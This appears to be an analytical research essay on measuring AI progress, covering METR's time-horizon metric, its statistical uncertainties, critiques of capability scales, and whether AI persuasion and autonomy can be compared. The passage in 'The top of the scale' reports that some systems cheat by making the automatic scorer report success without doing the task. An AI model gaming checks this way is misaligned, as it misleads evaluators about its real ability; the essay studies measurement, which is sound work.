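Kwa's note gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

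When METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026, the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and the interval narrowed to between about 3 and 12 hours. Estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new selection of tasks and to chance. A 20% difference between two models' estimates is therefore weak evidence that their abilities differ.

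Errors in the horizon estimates are partly shared across systems. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every system's horizon comes out too long. Comparisons between systems are therefore somewhat more reliable than the individual values, and the growth rate is more reliable still.

METR's analysis treats the human times as exact, so its confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about them. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa accepts that the horizons would rise but defends leaving the failures out, arguing that people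 often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

ErnestScribbler also calculated that if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This estimate comes from a pseudonymous forum post with code written mostly by AI, so it needs checking, but it points to a real choice about which people to time.

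Familiarity with a project can affect how long a task takes even more than skill does. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of repairs to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratios held generally, a 16-hour horizon based on newcomers' times would be between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours if based on the times of people who knew the code. A time horizon therefore depends on which people are used for comparison, as a human percentile in persuasion does.

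### Benchmark tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. Much of the argument rests on differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real work. A computer must be able to score the result of each task, which leaves little room for judgement. Few tasks require managing a scarce resource, and few penalise a single mistake. None involve cooperating or competing with others.

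Witkin's conclusion goes too far. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work difficult, such as an environment that changes while the system is working. Systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. That counts against the idea that progress is limited to tidy problems, although even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

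The tasks used to measure time horizons don't involve other people, which is the most important gap for a comparison with persuasion. A system could become much more persuasive without its time horizon increasing. The measure also excludes plans that depend on persuasion, such as one in which an agent needs an employee to give it a password before it can continue.

AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own work, which allows a rough check. Besides the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, OpenAI estimated a 35% success rate for its agents on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If we use the middle of each range as the task length, METR's formula fitted to these two points gives a β of about 0.46, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

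Two neighbouring points are a weak basis for a curve, but Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Naam concludes that estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times the real 80% horizons.

These factors overstate the error in METR's measurements, because Naam compares the companies' figures with horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15 times shorter than the four hours for Mythos Preview, which is within the 5-to-18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers. If OpenAI based its estimates on people who know its systems, the two figures could differ that much even with equally capable AI. But Mythos Preview is an older model from another company, so this comparison doesn't rule out that real work is also harder in ways that aren't reflected in METR's tasks. It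 is safest to treat METR's figure as a measure of how a system does on self-contained software tasks, and to expect much shorter horizons inside a company.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen tested this by replacing log₂(t) with a flexible curve, f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

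The curve had to be the same for all 26 systems. It could be steep in some places and flat in others, but it could not fall. The result was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for these systems than one that takes two minutes.

There is good evidence that the flat stretch is real. Fithian and Nguyen repeatedly fitted their formula to some groups of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. It predicted better than a straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures, and most of the improvement was in predictions for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

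4-minute and 15-minute tasks are about equally hard, so a system with an even chance of completing the former needs only a small improvement to have an even chance of completing the latter. This is why the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The correction mostly affects the older part of the trend. It changed the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, moving some outside METR's confidence intervals, but the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

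Fithian and Nguyen also found evidence in favour of METR's chart. Their formula gives each system an ability, α, that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After they stretched and shifted these abilities to fit METR's chart, the abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The abilities were a closer match than Fithian and Nguyen's own corrected horizons.

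This is probably because METR's straight line averages over the flat stretch. A system's α depends on its results on every task, and most tasks lie outside that stretch, so the straight line estimates ability roughly correctly but converts it into minutes incorrectly. Equal multiples on METR's chart may therefore correspond to nearly equal gains in α, even though equal multiples of a correctly estimated horizon do not.

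On these software tasks, α forms an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, but only if the formula correctly describes how ability and difficulty combine. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, doubts that benchmark results support more than a ranking.

### The top of the scale

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks that it completes. Its longest task is about 30 hours, and it is running out of tasks that systems fail. The January 2026 collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of them. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task, so it came from extending the curve beyond the data.

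On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A value above that is best read as "at least 16 hours". It can show that a system has passed a threshold of one working day, but not whether the system is close to a threshold of one working month.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Some systems make the automatic scorer report a success without doing the task, so METR searches the runs for suspicious behaviour and has several people review what it finds. They then have to decide how to score a run in which the system cheated.

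Suppose that on 16-hour tasks a system succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if METR leaves those runs out. With a β of 0.6, the corresponding horizons are about 26, 10 and 16 hours. None of the three is simply correct. A system that cheats might have been able to do the task properly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, but counting it as a success gives the system credit for work it didn't do.

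METR has tried to extend the range of difficulty its tasks can measure. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America, as well as more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The longer tasks are again hard enough for strong systems to fail, but their human completion times are estimates, which are hard to check when a task would take a professional weeks.

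Fithian and Nguyen had warned a month earlier that difficulty might not keep rising evenly beyond the existing tasks. With another flat stretch, horizons would jump from days to weeks after a modest improvement, while a steep stretch would make them appear to stall even as systems kept getting better.

The unit's meaning also becomes less clear. METR's older tasks are all self-contained, while people who spend months on a project usually work with others. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole project with no feedback. We can't tell from the January 2026 figures, because none of the tasks behind them involved going back and forth with a person.

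## Why can one scale not be converted into the other?

Miles can be converted into kilometres because both measure distance, and one mile is always 1.609 kilometres. Converting miles into hours also requires knowing the speed, since a three-hour drive might cover 30 miles in city traffic or 200 miles on a motorway.

A formula can convert one scale into another only if things that are equal on the first are always equal on the second. Time horizons and persuasive effects don't meet this condition. In the second debate experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, slower replies and shorter messages reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points. The models themselves did not change, so neither did their time horizons. The same time horizon therefore corresponded to two persuasive effects, but a formula converting hours into percentage points could give only one.

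Someone could still use a time horizon to predict a persuasive effect, much as a doctor can guess a patient's weight from their height. If newer models tend to be better at both persuasion and long tasks, the prediction will often be close. But it depends on the two abilities continuing to rise together, so it can't show whether persuasion has begun to rise faster than autonomy.

### What the two numbers hold constant

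Persuasion researchers measure how large an effect a system has on a fixed task, whereas METR sets a success rate of 50% and estimates the system's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the system falls below that rate. The persuasion counterpart of a time horizon would be something like the most firmly held belief that a system can change in half of its conversations.

An average over people also doesn't show who changed. An effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. A campaign in a close election might prefer the first result, and a fraudster would prefer the second. A time horizon summarises success over tasks, so it has no corresponding average over people.

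The attitude scale ends at 100, while task length has no upper limit. This difference is the easiest to remove, because a formula can convert a bounded scale into an unbounded one. But many formulas can do this, and they assign different sizes to the same gain near the top of the attitude scale.

The people being persuaded can also change. If they learn to distrust chatbots, the same model will persuade less next year than it does now. Their distrust doesn't make it harder for the model to write a program that passes an automatic test. A falling persuasive effect can therefore result from weaker models or more resistant people, while a falling score on a fixed set of tasks can result only from the AI system or chance.

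### Rescaling and crossing dates

Comparing dates is still possible. A monotone transformation keeps values in the same order but may stretch or compress the gaps between them. The table shows two invented trends, each on two scales. The stretched persuasion score is 2 raised to half the number of percentage points. The last column counts how many times the time horizon has doubled from one hour.

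| Year | Persuasion (pp) | Persuasion (stretched) | Autonomy (hours) | Autonomy (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 32 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 128 | 32 | 5 |
| 6 | 16 | 256 | 64 | 6 |

Persuasion rises steadily when measured in percentage points, while autonomy accelerates when measured in hours. On the other two scales, the same invented systems show persuasion accelerating and autonomy rising steadily. There is no basis in the numbers for preferring one pair of scales over the other.

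A crossing date doesn't depend on this choice. Persuasion reaches 14 pp in year 5. On the stretched scale 14 pp is 128, and persuasion reaches that in year 5 too. In general, let s(t) be the best system's score at time t, c the threshold, and g a rescaling that always gives a higher score a higher value. Then

s(t) ≥ c exactly when g(s(t)) ≥ g(c).

The two conditions hold at the same times, so they first become true on the same date. A trend's speed, however, depends on the scale. After rescaling by g, the speed is g′(s(t)) × s′(t), the old speed multiplied by the slope of g, and people can choose a g with almost any slope.

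The argument also holds if we rescale persuasion and autonomy differently. If we set a threshold for each, we can say which ability reached its threshold first without converting percentage points into hours.

### How the choice of thresholds reverses the order

If the thresholds are 6 pp for persuasion and 32 hours for autonomy, persuasion reaches its threshold in year 1 of the invented data and autonomy in year 5. If the thresholds are 14 pp and 4 hours instead, autonomy reaches its threshold in year 2 and persuasion in year 5. Both orders correctly describe the same systems.

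If both trends keep rising, the choice of thresholds can reverse the order in which they arrive. Persuasion arrives first if its threshold is its level on an early date and autonomy's threshold is autonomy's level on a later date. Swapping the dates makes autonomy arrive first. A writer who has already seen the data can therefore report either order without misreporting any number, which is a good reason to set the thresholds before looking at the trends.

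Changing the scale also requires changing the threshold. In the earlier example with a β of 0.6, a system's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so a threshold of 16 hours on the 50% scale corresponds to about 3.2 hours on the 80% scale. Keeping the threshold at 16 hours after switching to 80% horizons makes it much harder to reach. If horizons double every year, systems would reach it 2.3 years later.

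Crossing dates can also change if a new measure ranks systems differently. In OpenAI's con-artist test, the version of o1 with safety measures got paid more often than the version without them but took less money. No order-preserving conversion can turn payment frequency into the amount taken, because the two scores rank the versions in opposite orders. The scores measure different things, so each has its own crossing date.

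### Standard deviations and growth rates

Dividing each score by the standard deviation of human scores gives both results the same unit, but it does not show that equal steps on a scale are equal improvements. The division applies one number to a whole trend, so the trend keeps its shape, whether steady or accelerating.

The human standard deviation also measures how much people differ from one another, which has little to do with how good the AI is. The AI's lead over Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters would shrink from 8 standard deviations to 1.1 if their standard deviation were 5 percentage points instead of 0.7.

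For autonomy, the answer even depends on whether the spread is in hours or in doublings. People have time horizons too, since they also fail at long tasks. Suppose that programmers have a median horizon of 2 hours, and that their horizons, counted in doublings, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling. A system with a horizon of 16 hours is three doublings above the median, so it is 3 standard deviations ahead. In hours, the same programmers have an average horizon of 2.54 and a standard deviation of 2.00, which puts the system

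(16 − 2.54) / 2.00 = 6.7

standard deviations ahead. An AI persuader that is 5 standard deviations above its human rivals would be further ahead than this system on the first calculation and less far ahead on the second.

Comparing growth rates doesn't work either. In the invented data, persuasion gains 2 pp a year and autonomy doubles every year, and a gain of 2 pp can't be ranked against a doubling. Doubling times can be compared, but the comparison is misleading because persuasion takes two years to double from 4 pp to 8 pp and four years to double again. It seems to slow down even though it gains the same amount every year.

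Doubling times also depend on where zero is set. Suppose an AI's persuasive effect, measured against a control group, rises from 8 to 10 percentage points, an increase of 25%. Measured against a human persuader whose effect is 7 points, the AI's lead triples from 1 point to 3. Researchers could reasonably report either result.

### Lewis's case against a vertical axis

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that we have no scale of AI capability on which equal steps represent equal improvements. If that is also true of persuasion and autonomy separately, the claim that one is improving faster fails for that reason alone, apart from the problem of matching the two scales.

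Lewis describes two links, one between a test score and what the test measures, and one between what the test measures and what people care about. A ranking holds even if both links are only approximate. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. Concluding that they are 50% better would be absurd, because both links would have to be almost exact.

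Statistical models don't remove this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using an S-shaped curve to convert scores into distances between models. On this curve, the step from a score of 50% to 88% is twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. But Lewis cites a comparison in which a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fitted the scores about as well as the curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864 respectively). On the straight line, the higher step is only 1.65 times as large as the lower one. The fits don't show which shape is right, so the distances depend partly on Epoch's choice of curve.

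The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, while time horizons have grown faster and faster. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different axes. On METR's tasks, completing another 6% of the collection corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same runs therefore show steady progress when plotted by tasks completed and rapidly accelerating progress when plotted in hours.

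Lewis also points out that if ability were proportional to hours, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Lewis concedes that this may be an unfair example, since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, estimates at that length are very uncertain, and the gain on the 80% horizon was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any steady exponential trend leads to the same kind of result. With a doubling time of six months, the latest seven months always bring a larger gain than all of earlier history.

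Lewis attributes the exponential trend to the time people need for the tasks. That time seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady progress through harder tasks would look exponential when measured in hours.

This is a good argument against treating hours as a measure of ability, but a weaker one against treating them as a measure of the amount of work. For someone who wants to know how long a piece of human work an AI can take over, 719 minutes is still 426 more than 293, however little the model improved. The economic value of that work is a separate question. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, though the gain comes with many caveats.

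A change in the tasks can also look like a change in the speed of progress. METR's collection combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and a longer task is a little like a series of short ones. If a system must get ten steps right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its overall success rate from 35% to 60%. A small improvement therefore has a larger effect once systems reach the longer tasks. Lewis suggests that this could explain why growth in time horizons seemed to speed up in 2024, at about the point where systems moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Any such distortion would also affect a comparison with the speed of progress in persuasion.

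One of Lewis's examples also matters for crossing dates, because these require the scale to rank systems correctly. Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks. Changing those failures to successes in the data lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. A system that succeeds at more tasks can therefore rank lower. The drop is about 0.4 doublings, which would shift a crossing date by two or three months at the pace Cotra gives. That hardly matters if persuasion and autonomy cross their thresholds years apart, but it could reverse their order if they cross within the same few months.

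### Objections to Lewis

A commenter on LessWrong objects that the ECI and time horizons have a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that both measure something real. Lewis agrees that this partly validates the measures, but as rankings rather than as distances. The invented table supports Lewis, because its hours and doublings have a correlation of 0.88 even though only one of them accelerates.

Another reply recommends taking the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the trend a straight line. Lewis answers that this makes the chart easier to read but doesn't establish whether ability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares task duration to a score used for ranking players. Doubling a player's Bradley–Terry score doubles their odds of winning, and the logarithm of the score is their Elo rating, apart from a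 choice of units. On this view, hours are like odds, and the number of doublings is like an Elo rating. Both measures are meaningful, and people still have to choose which one to call progress.

A reader of the essay also questions the comparison with temperature, since different kinds of thermometer can disagree between their shared calibration points. Lewis discusses this history too. Physicists eventually arrived at a good temperature scale by improving their theory and instruments together over a long time. Something similar may happen for AI, but nobody has such a theory of persuasion or autonomy yet.

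### Are hours a more natural unit?

Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, is less critical of time horizons. Vaintrob mainly criticizes benchmarks that report the share of a mixed set of questions that a model gets right. FrontierMath, for example, had 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more than the last one, it may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned a single skill that solves 60 similar problems. Vaintrob thinks such scores can roughly rank models and show when they pass a milestone, but can't show whether progress is speeding up. Time horizons are among the exceptions Vaintrob calls "natural" metrics, because they estimate a real-world quantity.

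An hour of human work is easier to interpret than a point on FrontierMath, but a time horizon also depends on a mixed set of tasks. METR acknowledges that it hasn't precisely defined the wider population of tasks its collection comes from. Different reasonable ways of extending the collection could produce quite different trends.

By Vaintrob's standard, money donated is a more natural unit for persuasion than a rating from 0 to 100. However, two natural units do not always convert into each other. Centimetres and years are natural units for height and age, and children grow taller as they get older, but nobody can say whether a child is further ahead in height or in age without comparing that child with others.

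One of Vaintrob's readers proposed another solution, Elo ratings, which would treat every benchmark as a series of contests between models. A lead of 100 Elo points means about a 64% chance of winning, whatever the contest, so persuasion and autonomy would share a unit. But the size of a lead depends on how much luck the contest involves. Lewis imagines a job applicant, Alice, who is 10% more productive than her rival, Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will often choose Bob. Alice's Elo lead is much larger with the first employer, although her productivity is the same. A single conversation is a noisier test of a persuader than an automatic check is of a program, so Elo leads in programming could be larger for this reason alone.

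Another option is to report the percentage of humans whom a model outperforms at each task. This can give matching thresholds for persuasion and autonomy, but it only ranks the model against humans, so it can't show which ability is improving faster.

One could also reply by asking when people can expect a trend that has been straight so far to stay straight. This matters because the choice of axis affects forecasts of when a trend will cross a threshold, though not the date of a past crossing. Suppose only years 0 to 2 of the invented autonomy trend have happened. A forecaster who expects the horizon to keep growing by 2 hours a year, its latest gain, will predict that it reaches 32 hours in year 16. One who expects it to keep doubling every year will predict that it gets there in year 5.

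Measuring a trend in a natural unit doesn't show which forecaster is right. Dollars are a very natural unit, but according to a comment on Lewis's essay, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years if its growth continued. Forecasters need a reason to think that whatever drives a trend will continue, and a straight line on a well-chosen chart is only weak evidence of that.

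### Justifying a threshold

Thresholds avoid the problem of unequal steps, but someone still has to show that a threshold marks something important. Jeff Caruso runs Q16, a company that asks a panel to judge how close AI is to a defined threshold. In a comment on Lewis's essay, he accepts that defining a threshold carries the same risk as a scale of capability, "just moved one level up". Lewis similarly argues that a forecast of when a trend will reach some number of hours matters only if that number marks a transformation. Likewise, anyone who calls an effect of 13 pp dangerous has to explain how a change in ratings right after a chat leads to harm.

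Setting a common threshold is easier than finding a scale with equal steps. To set the pass mark for a driving test, examiners need evidence that people who pass drive more safely than people who fail. They don't need to know whether the difference between two and four mistakes matters as much as the difference between ten and twelve. Comparing persuasion and autonomy requires two equally strict pass marks, one for each.

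## Can persuasion and autonomy be put on one scale?

Common thresholds can show which ability reaches a given level first, but only a shared scale could show which is improving faster. The most direct way to build one would be to measure persuasion, like autonomy, by how long the same work takes a skilled human. A system would then score three hours on persuasion if it could win over the kind of people who take a skilled persuader three hours, and twelve hours on autonomy if it could complete software tasks that take a programmer twelve.

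### Time horizons outside software

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR tried to measure time horizons for other kinds of work. Its researchers used nine existing benchmarks for which they could estimate human times and find many models' scores. The table shows the results.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
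| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

METR measured programming and computer use on the same scale, task length, so it could compare both how capable models were and how fast they were improving. In mid-2025, the best models could complete programming tasks of an hour or more but computer-use tasks of only a minute or two, and both lengths were doubling at similar rates. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind programming. People who say that persuasion is ahead of autonomy are trying to make the same kind of comparison.

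The individual horizon estimates are rough. For some benchmarks, METR had only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope β of its curve (how quickly success declines as tasks get longer). For those benchmarks, it assumed the average slope of its own software tasks, about 0.6 per doubling of human time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the real slope was much steeper. Assuming 0.6 there made the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini appear much longer than those of older models, when it was only somewhat longer.

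A time horizon also makes sense only if human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, where the slope measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length lowers a 50% success rate only to 44%.

Questions about videos did not qualify. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this mostly shows that length isn't what makes the questions hard. METR suspects that answering a question takes about the same number of steps however long the video is. Irrelevant footage in the longer videos doesn't seem to explain the result, because in a benchmark that marks the parts of each video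 needed for the answer, the length of those parts hardly affected the success of the model METR tested.

Price was also a poor guide to difficulty. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse at the expensive ones, so a "price horizon" for o1 would have been meaningless, even though everyone understands money as a unit. Measuring persuasion by the size of the donation a system can obtain would likewise require checking that larger donations are harder for it to get.

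### Tasks from the wider labour market

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested work that is closer to persuasion. Its more than 6,000 tasks came from a US government list of what people do in their jobs, including jobs in sales, law and social services. Forty-one language models wrote answers to examples of these tasks. People with experience in the relevant occupation estimated how long each task would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it was usable without edits.

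Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. When a task took people ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which lowers a success rate of 60% to about 53%. That is a slope of 0.08 per doubling of task length, a third of METR's minimum. The slope was 0.05 for sales tasks, and success on legal tasks did not measurably decline with length. METR's rule applies to individual models, while these figures pool all 41, but the individual curves were not generally steeper.

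When Mertens and colleagues refitted data from METR's software tasks, they got a slope four times as steep as the one from their own data. Errors in the workers' time estimates could explain part of the gap. To explain all of it, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, so differences in the kind of work probably explain more of the gap.

When the slope is shallow, a small gain in success rate produces a large increase in time horizon. At a slope of 0.08 per doubling, a model doubles its horizon by improving from a 60% success rate to 62%, whereas at METR's 0.6 it would have to reach 73%. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the horizons of the best models doubled every 2.7 months, yet success on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They therefore prefer to track success rates. Their curve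 for all the models together gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than three seconds, and neither number would help someone decide what to delegate.

These tasks still don't include persuasive conversations. Each one had to fit into a single written prompt, so Mertens and colleagues excluded work that depends on repeated exchanges with other people. A sales task could be writing an offer, but not answering a customer's objections. The slope for persuasion might therefore be steeper or shallower than for sales tasks. But the results show that METR's 0.6 is a poor default outside software.

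### Anchoring persuasion to human time

Fithian and Nguyen call the general method behind time horizons capability anchoring. It expresses an estimated ability in an outside unit that predicts task difficulty, and it has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each system together, from the pattern of successes and failures. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for exams, can do this.
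2. Fit a curve that relates these difficulties to the outside unit, such as human time.
3. Find the difficulty at which a system has an even chance of success, and use the curve to convert it into human time.

The first step is already difficult for persuasion. Every system can attempt the same programming task, but someone who has changed their mind can't be persuaded afresh by the next system. The "task" would have to be persuading a group, such as people who rate a policy between 20 and 30 out of 100, and researchers would randomly assign its members to different persuaders.

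Fithian and Nguyen also list five questions for judging whether an anchored ability measures what people take it to measure. For METR's software tasks, they studied only the last two and assumed good answers to the first three. All five questions are open for persuasion.

The tasks may not represent the ability that people care about. Hackenburg and colleagues studied chats between strangers, and warn that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A horizon based on these chats would be weak evidence of how well an AI could out-argue someone's doctor or best friend.

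Another question is whether one number for each task and one for each system are enough. AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across the ten policy issues. It was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly unfavourable to the policy (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those who were fairly favourable (the 75th). A single ability could still explain this, because people who already agree have less room to move. It could less easily explain a change in ranking, where one persuader is better at changing opinions and another is better at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-heavy conversations did less to produce political action. Each system may therefore need at least two persuasion scores, one for changing opinions and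 one for getting people to act.

The unit must also have the same clear meaning for every task. For a programming task, human time runs from reading the instructions to producing a program that passes the test. For persuasion, it's less clear when to start and stop the clock. The debaters spent about eight hours on paid preparation before their first real conversation, and a listener may change their mind days later while thinking alone. The conversations don't show how long persuasion takes, because they ended after at most ten turns and participants could leave after two. Some people would never change their minds, so the task of persuading them has no human time.

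The last two questions are whether human time predicts AI's success, and whether equal steps in human time mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Neither can be answered until someone measures suitable human times. Even then, AI's success rate at persuasion could stay flat over some range of human times, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes in software. This would happen if people who take an hour to persuade were mostly more talkative, rather than more resistant, than people who take ten minutes.

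### Turning converted opponents into hours

A tempting shortcut is to borrow METR's slope. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI. For the different classes of human persuader, the share was between 24% and 34%. The log-odds are:

ln(0.48 / 0.52) = −0.08

ln(0.34 / 0.66) = −0.66

ln(0.24 / 0.76) = −1.15

AI's lead is therefore between 0.58 and 1.07. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.0 to 1.8 doublings of human time. Someone could then claim that AI can handle persuasion tasks 2 to 3.5 times as long as human persuaders can, and compare this directly with progress in software.

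Dividing by 0.6 assumes that people who take twice as long to persuade are harder for AI to persuade by exactly that amount. METR measured the 0.6 slope on software tasks, without any persuasion data. The table shows the same persuasion data converted with other slopes.

| Slope per doubling | Source of the slope | AI's lead in doublings | AI's lead as a multiple of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
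| 0.6 | METR's software tasks | 1.0 to 1.8 | 2 to 3.5 |
| 0.25 | METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 2.3 to 4.3 | 5 to 20 |
| 0.08 | All tasks in Mertens and colleagues | 7 to 13 | 140 to 9,400 |
| 0.05 | Sales tasks in Mertens and colleagues | 11 to 20 | 1,700 to 900,000 |

If human time didn't predict AI success at all, the slope would be zero and there would be no conversion. The persuasion experiments give no reason to prefer one row over another.

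The percentages also include people who would have switched sides after a neutral chat. METR corrects for a similar problem, lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. If 10% of opponents switched without any attempt to persuade them, applying METR's correction would raise AI's lead at a slope of 0.6 to between 1.2 and 2.3 doublings.

An experiment could supply the missing slope for persuasion. Researchers would group opponents of various policies by issue and strength of objection. They would randomly assign members of each group to talk with skilled human persuaders for ten minutes, an hour or several sessions over a week, and estimate how long the persuaders need to convert half the group. AI systems would talk with other members of the same groups. If the AI systems' success rate declined steadily from groups that human persuaders need ten minutes to convert to groups that they need a week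 to convert, that decline would give the slope.

The researchers would have to assign conversation lengths at random, because when people choose how long to talk, a conversation may run long because the listener is interested or because they are stubborn. They would also have to keep the groups that human persuaders never converted in the data, recording only that their human time exceeds the longest time tested.

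Such an experiment might find that harder persuasion fails more often but doesn't take people longer. Fithian and Nguyen warn that human time may not be the best unit in every field, and give robotics as an example. For persuasion, a better unit might be how firmly people hold a belief. A system's horizon would then be the most firmly held belief that it can change half the time. That could be a good measure of persuasion, but it wouldn't be in hours, so it couldn't be compared with a time horizon for software.

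### A joint index of ability

Another proposal is to estimate one general ability from many tests and add persuasion to the tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index already does the first part. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

score = σ(a × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the index's S-shaped curve, which keeps scores between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

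Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks, but a model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one shows how much harder the new one is. The method can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The fit gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65.

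They also linked the index to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known horizons, tested it on the rest and found a close match (R² = 0.85). In minutes, the formula is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, and the time doubles with each increase of 0.19 in the index. If persuasion tests were added to the index, the formula would seem to convert a persuasion score into hours.

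Using the formula to convert persuasion scores into time horizons would be a mistake. Each model has only one ability score, C, so the formula assumes that the same ability produces good persuasion and good software. If a developer trained a model to be more persuasive but no better at programming, its higher persuasion scores would raise C, and the formula would give it a longer time horizon even though it couldn't complete any new software tasks.

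The assumption also prevents the index from showing whether persuasion is improving faster than autonomy, because a single number represents both abilities. The index could still show that models reach 50% on a persuasion test before they reach it on a software test, since the persuasion test would have a lower D. But the persuasion test's designers could raise its D by choosing more stubborn listeners, which might reverse the order.

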